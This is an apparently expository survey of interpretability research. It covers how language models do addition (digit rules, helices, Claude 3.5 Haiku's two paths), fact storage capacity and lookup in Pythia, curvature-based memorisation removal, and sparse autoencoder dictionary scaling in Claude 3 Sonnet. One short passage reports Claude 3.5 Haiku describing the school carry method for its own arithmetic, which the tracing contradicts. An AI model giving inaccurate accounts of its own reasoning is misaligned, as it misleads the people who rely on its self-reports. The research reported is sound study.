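A network that only does sums can be explained completely. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add whole numbers digit by digit and verified its entire algorithm, including how it handles rare cases. The arithmetic that language models learn as a by-product of predicting text has proved harder to describe.

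Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68 with numbers up to 300. They found the parts that matter by activation patching, in which they replaced one part's activation with its value from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. For addition, six attention heads and the MLPs preserved 97% of the correct answer's score when the researchers fixed all other heads at their average values. The heads mostly copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

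In those layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation, or 3,200 in total. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active across all pairs of numbers and compared the plots with a list of possible rules. A rule might concern the range of a number, its remainder when divided by some number, its digits, or whether the two numbers are equal. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. This helps with 226 − 68, but doesn't distinguish 158 from the other numbers in the range. Other neurons raise the scores of answers with other properties, and the right answer ends up with the highest total. The researchers matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

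When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. It did not fall further partly because several kinds of rule support each answer. Problems the model got wrong matched the rules of more neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. In snapshots of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training, the rules built up gradually, with no sign of the switch between mechanisms that occurs in modular addition.

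The 91% figure makes the rules look more precise than they are. A neuron counted as matching a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated it most, and the researchers had compiled the list of rules by looking at neurons. Their main tests removed neurons rather than replacing each one with its supposed rule, so they show that these neurons matter on the expected problems, but not that the rules alone would reproduce the model's answers.

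### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models of similar size (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first looked at how the models store numbers, and found that a number a in the residual stream is well described by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360° × a / T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a single T, the cosine and sine move around a circle as a advances along a line, which traces a helix, so they call the structure with all four values of T a generalised helix.

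They tested this in GPT-J by changing the first number in a sum, then restoring the original number's activation at one layer. At the best layer, the real activation raised the original answer's score by 8.34. An activation rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. Nine numbers therefore preserved most of the effect of the full activation, which has 4,096.

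They propose that the models add by rotating, much as the Clock algorithm does for modular addition. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

| T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

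The last row would be enough if the angles were exact, but 94 and 96 are each only 3.6° from 95 on that circle. The shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers far more clearly, and the straight part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helices, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

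They suspect that the MLPs perform the addition by using the usual trigonometric identities to combine two helices into one, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. On some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the relevant information than the general-purpose directions did, so the models may also store numbers in other ways.

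### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features in place of neurons. They found two parallel paths. One approximates the answer. In this path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one for adding 6 and 9 as last digits, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

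It takes both paths to get the answer. The numbers near 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. In general, the last digit narrows the answer to numbers ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model uses the same narrow rule in very different settings, so a description of the model needs to include it only once.

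When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The tracing showed no such steps. The model's explanation is short, easy to understand and leads to the right answer, but it gets the intermediate steps wrong.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts largely agree on what the models compute. A neuron that reads the circle for T = 10 and stays inactive below some threshold responds to numbers with certain last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it with a digit rule. A neuron that similarly reads the circle for T = 100 responds to a range of numbers. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also separate last digits from approximate size. One account describes how the model stores numbers, while the other two describe the parts that read and combine them.

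Even so, the two groups interpret this differently. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as part of a larger collection of rules, and conclude that the models have no single coherent algorithm for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark see one algorithm, though they allow that it may be one of several that a model uses together. To settle this, researchers would have to explain how the neurons combine. In the Pizza networks for modular addition, one formula could replace hundreds of neurons because their preferred angles were evenly spread. If the neurons in a language model are spread as regularly over ranges and remainders, a short formula could replace the list of rules. That formula would have to apply to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

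The experiments are also hard to compare directly. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt. It got 23% right when Nikankin and colleagues gave it bare problems with numbers up to 300. A mechanism that works well for small numbers may be unreliable for larger ones. In all these models, numbers up to at least 99 are also single tokens. A model that processes one digit at a time would need some other method to combine the digits.

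### When a set of rules is shorter than the table

A set of rules can be much shorter than a full table of answers, as the two paths for 36 + 59 show. A full table for numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and takes about 76,000 bits. Two smaller tables can replace it. The first gives the last digit of the sum for all 100 pairs of last digits. The second groups the numbers into 20 bands of five (0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on) and gives the sum of the middle values for each of the 400 pairs of bands. This estimate is never off by more than 4, so the last digit is always enough to determine the exact answer. For 36 + 59, the middle values are 37 and 57, which add up to 94, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Together the two tables have 500 entries and take about 2,400 bits, roughly a thirtieth of the full table. This is only an illustration, since the real features of Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap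 and don't form such neat bands.

However large the numbers get, this scheme never shrinks the full table by more than a factor of 25. For numbers up to 999, the full table has a million entries and the two small tables have 40,100. The school method of carrying digits, by contrast, stays the same length for numbers of any size. A bag of rules can therefore be a compression without being an algorithm in the usual sense. One way to tell them apart is to widen the range of inputs and check whether the description keeps growing.

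Only a rough estimate is possible for the rules in Llama3-8B. There are 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, and a table of the answers takes about 836,000 bits. If naming each neuron's rule and stating its strength takes 30 bits, the 3,200 rules take 96,000 bits, about a ninth as much. But the rules are approximate, so the real total must also include the corrections needed to reproduce the model's answers, and nobody has counted those.

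By this measure, a cruder description does better. Llama3-8B gets 97% of these sums right, so one could say that it adds and list the exceptions. Even if the exceptions follow no pattern, this takes about 43,000 bits and reproduces every answer, right or wrong. But it doesn't explain how the model adds, and the weights are a fairer baseline for an explanation of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas have 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons, and replace nearly 19 million incoming weights. At 16 bits per number, the formulas are about 150 times shorter than those weights but about 26 times longer than the table of all 10,000 sums.

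### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A network can predict accurately without having learned the rule behind its data. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns before Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns such a law. They trained it on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen, then trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet. If the network had learned something like Newton's laws, it should have needed only a few examples.

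The network predicted the forces badly. The researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions, but the ones they found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for forces.

They applied a similar test to Othello. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and looked at the labels it gave to other games, repeating this with many different labellings. They measured

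respect for state = probability of the same label for two games that reach the same board

separation of states = 1 − probability of the same label for two games that reach different boards

A network that always answers 0 scores 1 on respect for state and 0 on separation of states, so both measures are needed. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks extended the labels based more on which moves were legal next than on the board itself. As a result, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

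This result and the earlier finding of a board inside Othello-GPT can both be true, because the experiments measure different things. Probes and interventions show that a network represents the board and uses it to predict the next move. The test by Vafa and colleagues shows what the network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. Training rewarded the network only for getting the legal moves right, so it did little to make the network distinguish boards that allow the same moves. The result also depends on how the further training changes the weights, and a different way of adapting the network might make more use of the board. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores on their test also did better on new tasks that depend on the underlying state.

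## Stored facts in language models

Addition, Othello and planetary orbits follow short rules, whether or not a network learns them, but no rule gives a particular person's birthday. A language model that can state a million birthdays must have stored them, and an explanation that lets a reader predict its answers must contain them too. A complete explanation of a language model must therefore be long enough to include the arbitrary facts it has stored.

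### Why arbitrary facts cannot be shortened

Suppose a model has stored N facts, each with K equally likely values, and no fact helps anyone guess another. There are Kᴺ possible lists of answers, so singling out the right one takes

log₂(Kᴺ) = N log₂ K bits

A cleverer code doesn't help, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Any code can shorten at most about two lists in a million by 20 bits or more.

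If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, each takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits to record. The birthdays of a million people then take about 8.5 million bits, or roughly one megabyte, even if the reader already has the names in an agreed order.

Many real facts are less arbitrary than that. Adding an "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, so a list needs only the exceptions, such as "child". Researchers at Google DeepMind call this memorisation with rules of thumb. A hint reduces the number of bits needed to store a fact, but not to zero. An athlete's sport takes 1.58 bits if three sports are equally likely. If the athlete's name makes one sport 80% likely and the others 10% each, the average falls to 0.92 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that the year an institution was founded still takes about 9 bits, because general knowledge narrows it only to about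 500 plausible years.

### How many bits a model can store

To measure how much a model stores, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training data contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work, nearly all drawn at random. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, which repeated the test in 2025, puts the information at about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The birth date accounts for 16 bits. The place of work adds no information because the employer determines it.

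Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum information it must have stored. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, this was about 2 bits per parameter (nearly all parameters are weights) across many model sizes and shapes. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit. Even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits, so facts do not have to be stored in neurons. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

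Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorization by how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the strings. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 strings. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits added no storage.

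Two newer estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on the model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2 bits per parameter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million birthdays |
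|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 2.4 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 4.3 million |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, random strings | at least 2 | at most 4.3 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 8.5 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 11 million |

The capacity depends on what a model stores and how researchers train it, so none of these figures holds for every model. Even the highest may be too low, since a model could store more with longer or better training.

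At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, as much information as 1.6 billion birthdays. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The weights take up eight times as much space, 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. A model full of arbitrary facts could therefore still have a description several times shorter than its weights, but it would be too long for anyone to take in.

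Models trained on ordinary text probably store less than this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, the models stored only a twentieth as much about people whose facts appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues found that when a model was trained on more real text than it had capacity to memorise, it retained less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. They suggest that a model without room to store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common.

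Li tested whether better training methods let newer models fit more facts into the same number of parameters. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and leaves out anything a model could work out by rule. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. On standard benchmarks, newer models match much larger old ones. If scores on this test had improved at the same rate, the score for a given size would have risen by 0.0129 a month. The measured rise was 0.0013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which partly builds in the link between score and size, but it is harder to see how this could have hidden an improvement over time. The result fits the counting argument well, because it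 suggests that better training can make skills more compact without reducing the room that obscure facts need.

### Looking for a lookup table in the neurons

The counting argument shows how large the table is but not how a network finds the right entry. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron. They tested the language model Pythia 2.8B on 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The prompt gave a golfer as an example, then named an athlete and left the sport for the model to fill in. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

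Google DeepMind's researchers could explain what happens before and after the lookup of an athlete's sport. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together. For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of one list of numbers for the first name and another for the surname. The MLPs in the next five layers turn this sum into a representation of the athlete, from which a simple weighted sum can read off the sport. Later attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a fixed weighted sum, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the attention heads that act after the name is joined and before the sport is read off, accuracy was 85% with the five MLP layers and up to 94% with more MLP layers.

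The lookup itself takes place in those five MLP layers, which have about 50,000 neurons. They cannot simply add up evidence from the two names. If each name contributed a fixed score for basketball, then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players scored above a cutoff, at least one of the swapped names would too. The neurons therefore have to respond to the combination of first name and surname.

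The team first tested whether single neurons do this directly. A neuron could add 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtract 1, and replace negative totals with zero. It would then be active only for the full name, and could add everything the model has stored about Jordan to the residual stream at once. If neurons worked this way, the five layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them reduced accuracy. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Jordan. In tests with nine such facts, a neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another, except for two facts that were both years.

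A third test measured how strongly each neuron responded to a combination of names, using

activation(both names) − activation(first name only) − activation(surname only) + activation(neither)

This quantity is zero for a neuron that only adds and positive for one that detects the combination. For the neurons that directly affect the reading of the sport, typically only about 23% of it arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers produced the rest.

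The other hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, and later layers look up the sport for each code. The early layers do break up much of the additive structure. But pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names alike, whereas the layers responded more strongly to known ones. The sport should also have been undetectable until the lookup began, but Google DeepMind found, using probes, that it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. A looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, fits the results but is very hard to disprove.

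One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was more active for baseball players than for others, and ablating it raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the heading "External Links". After more than six months of full-time work in total, the team largely gave up on explaining the lookup.

### Why the lookup may have no meaningful steps

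The team came to think that the task itself explained the failure. An image classifier can detect edges as a step towards recognising a car, because many cars have similar edges. In pure memorisation, the examples share no property that helps with the answer. Many athletes are called George, for example, but knowing that name hardly helps predict an athlete's sport. The useful information is specific to each athlete, so the intermediate steps can only be arbitrary mixtures of individual cases.

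For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else. Listing these values describes the neuron exactly, and adding up the lists for all the neurons gives the correct sport for each athlete. But this only describes one lookup table as the sum of many others. The team argues that pure memorisation allows no better description in terms of meaningful steps. They got no further with small networks trained on random labels, where no hidden regularity could have complicated the analysis.

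The argument rules out intermediate steps that stand for useful general properties, but not a short description of how the storage is organised, such as scrambling followed by lookup. Some athletes' surnames also give a clue to their sport, so the task isn't pure memorisation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

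The team lacked an explanation of how the weights produce the table of athletes and their sports. The table's length was not the obstacle here either, since the sports of 1,500 athletes take only about 2,400 bits, the size of 300 characters of plain text. The 50,000 neurons presumably store many other facts too, and the team acknowledges that 1,500 athletes' sports are too few facts to determine what so many neurons do.

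### Separating stored content from general computation

If stored facts resist explanation, it would help to set them aside and explain the rest of the model's computation. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two inside a model's weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift in a particular direction. Shifting weights that one memorised passage depends on may ruin that passage but leaves nearly all other text unaffected. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* explains that such a direction therefore has low curvature when averaged over a large body of text. A direction that many inputs use has higher average curvature.

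Suppose one passage in a thousand has a curvature of 100 along one direction and the others have none, while all thousand have a curvature of 1 along another direction. The average curvature is 0.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for the language model OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They split each weight matrix W into simple components:

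W = sum over i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each v is a pattern in the activations entering the matrix, each u is a pattern in how changes to the matrix's output affect the loss, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The average curvature of a component is approximately the product of the strengths of its two patterns. In two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

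The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations that the researchers had not used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also impaired other abilities, some much more than others.

| Task | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
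| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model's performance fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on naming the heads of companies but changed by only a few points on naming the largest city of a country. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

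These results are good evidence that reciting text and recalling rare facts depend on different weight directions from logical reasoning. But the separation is incomplete, since the loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.26 bits per token and some memorised text survived. The researchers also warn that deleted memories may return after further training. A direction with low average curvature is rarely important, but it doesn't necessarily store a fact. Arithmetic could have suffered because the model had memorised sums, or because a precise general mechanism, like the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, uses directions that matter for little else. Removing the recitation of text also doesn't reduce the remaining computation to a short algorithm, and the experiment doesn't show how hard that computation is to explain.

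Stored knowledge also affects how well models reason. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real facts with questions of the same structure about invented ones. Language models did significantly worse on the invented versions, and directly recalling the answers to the real ones was not the main reason. Familiar material seems to help with the reasoning itself, so an explanation of that reasoning may be incomplete if it ignores stored facts.

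Another option is to build the separation in from the start. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) proposes a base model for common knowledge and reasoning, with a separate bank of parameters for rarer knowledge. The system fetches only the part of the bank relevant to the current text. Researchers could then try to explain the base model and treat the bank as a database, provided that training keeps the two kinds of content separate.

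### Understanding a table without reading its entries

The *Fact Finding* team recommends treating a language model's early layers as a component that takes in a name and returns facts about it, and studying how later layers use those facts. Similarly, someone can understand how a database works without reading its records. The team expects most of the computation that matters for practical questions to happen in the later layers.

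Work on hand-built networks supports the idea that the way a network stores facts can have a short description. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives a method for setting an MLP's weights so that it returns a chosen value for each input. Under suitable conditions, the number of parameters grows with the number of facts at the same rate as the theoretical minimum. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports a construction that needs at most three times as many parameters as trained MLPs storing the same number of facts. Such a method explains how the hand-built network stores its facts, whatever they are. However, a trained network may store facts differently, and *Fact Finding* reports an unsuccessful attempt to find out how Pythia does it.

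Treating the lookup as a table is enough to find where a model retrieves an athlete's sport, which later parts use it, and whether the text before the name affects the result. In Pythia, that text had little effect. Researchers can also replace the retrieved sport with another and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

Nobody can predict which sport the model will name for a given athlete without knowing the entries in its lookup table. In the two-part code, "this is a lookup table" is a very short hypothesis, but all the entries still have to be written out as corrections. Running the model on a name reveals only that name's entry, which is enough for people who know which names to ask about. It doesn't show that the table contains no false or dangerous entry, because an unexpected entry could belong to any possible name, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token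 names alone.

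## Claude 3 Sonnet: how many features a dictionary needs

Even if researchers set aside stored facts, they have to describe the concepts a model uses to process text. They hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would list these concepts in a dictionary, but whoever trains an SAE has to choose the dictionary's size in advance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this size from the number of features in the network itself, which nobody knows.

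In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team found understandable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model.

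| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Features that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

"Never fired" means a feature stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many features that fired. Some of the others may just have been rare, since a feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

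In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so the list for any one token is fairly short, but the full dictionary is long. Reading a ten-word label for each of 12 million features at 250 words a minute would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

Many of the features had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers forced this feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, but not to misspellings in ordinary English. Forcing its activation up made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the researchers forced it down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code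 would have produced without the error.

Most of these features did not closely match any individual neuron. For 82% of those that Templeton and colleagues checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### Rare concepts and the London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

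To look for a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model the concept's name and took the five most active features on the last token. The model then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A feature described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely qualified as a Feynman feature, but it would not havequalified with "such as" in place of "especially". A missing feature doesn't mean that the dictionary has lost the information, because several features can specify a concept together. For example, a feature for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" together specify New York City.

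The researchers also looked for features representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then checked how often each concept's name appears in text like the SAEs' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones nearly always lacked one. In a dictionary with N working features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less than once in N tokens. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

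The researchers speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item occurs about 1/n as often as the most frequent one. If the nth most common concept occurs about once every n tokens, and a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, then a dictionary with N features will include concepts as rare as about one occurrence in N tokens.

The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model represents rare concepts less distinctly or the SAEs saw too few examples to learn them.

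### The cost of finding the rest

The researchers did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in this one layer, and thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They wrote that using the same method to find all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did.

The compute needed for training rises steeply because it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in an SAE's training data, ten times as many features need ten times as much data, so training takes a hundred times as much compute. By this reasoning, going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

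How much a partial dictionary covers depends on how common the missing features are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a layer has a billion features and that each occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/rank. This is an assumption, not a measurement of Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of all occurrences that the n most common features cover is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ (ln n + 0.58) / 21.3

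The top million features cover about 68% of occurrences, and the top 34 million cover about 84%. Making the dictionary ten times larger adds about 11 percentage points. If a typical token has 100 features present, a dictionary of the top 34 million lacks about 16 of them, even though it omits 966 million of the billion features.

The result depends heavily on how fast frequency is assumed to fall with rank. The top million features would cover over 99.9% of occurrences if frequency fell with the 1.5th power of rank, but only about 16% if it fell with the 0.74th power. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) measured powers of 0.74 and 0.57 for features ranked between 100 and 10,000 in two much smaller dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2. That suggests rare features together make up a large share of occurrences, but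 how often a dictionary's features fire may differ from how often the network's own concepts occur.

### One concept, several features

Claude 3 Sonnet knows every borough, and a full explanation has to include that knowledge, so part of the long tail must come from the network itself. But a dictionary can also grow by dividing the same concepts more finely.

This is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two narrower features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also had features with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, reports that only 7 of 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary appeared in some related form in the largest. This is one reader's count from a small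 sample, but it suggests that a larger dictionary doesn't simply add features to a smaller one.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a fault that is harder to notice, in which a specific feature absorbs part of a general one. In a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for starting with S. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the S component from it.

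The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE therefore incurs a smaller penalty if it switches off the general feature whenever the specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another. They found it in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it.

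An accurate label for the general feature would be "starts with S, except in 'short' and certain other words". These exceptions lengthen the explanation, but they appear to come from the SAE, which breaks up a simple concept that the network represents. A linear probe on the same activations identified first letters better than the best-matching features in any of the Gemma dictionaries.

The tests on Claude 3 Sonnet could easily have missed this problem because they mainly checked whether a concept was present when its feature was active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that it is harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears.

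### No size gives the basic parts

A dictionary would be easier to interpret if there were one size at which its features were the network's real building blocks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further.

Researchers tested whether small dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small were complete by inserting features from larger ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, which showed that the smaller dictionary lacked information. Others repeated what it already contained. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768.

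Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per object, so the sparsity penalty favours it. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same change increases the number of features from 20 to 100 without adding a concept.

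To find such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction with about four items from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's items, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

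Much of the long dictionary can therefore be compressed. Each of its 49,152 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream takes 768 numbers, or about 38 million in total. The shorter list, with a record of which items make up each feature and how strongly, takes about a seventeenth as many. But it captures only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it can't replace the dictionary. The study covered just two models and no dictionary as large as Anthropic's.

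### Curved families of features

Language models represent numbers on circles, as the work on arithmetic found, but a dictionary of straight directions fits a circle poorly. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, each covering a shorter arc. They worried that an SAE might use up its features on common curves like this and never represent rarer concepts.

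In their mathematical model, the ith most common feature family occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and giving a family n dictionary features reduces its loss in proportion to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of families the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many families. In one simulation where only the most common family was curved, a dictionary with 100 million features found just 3 million families.

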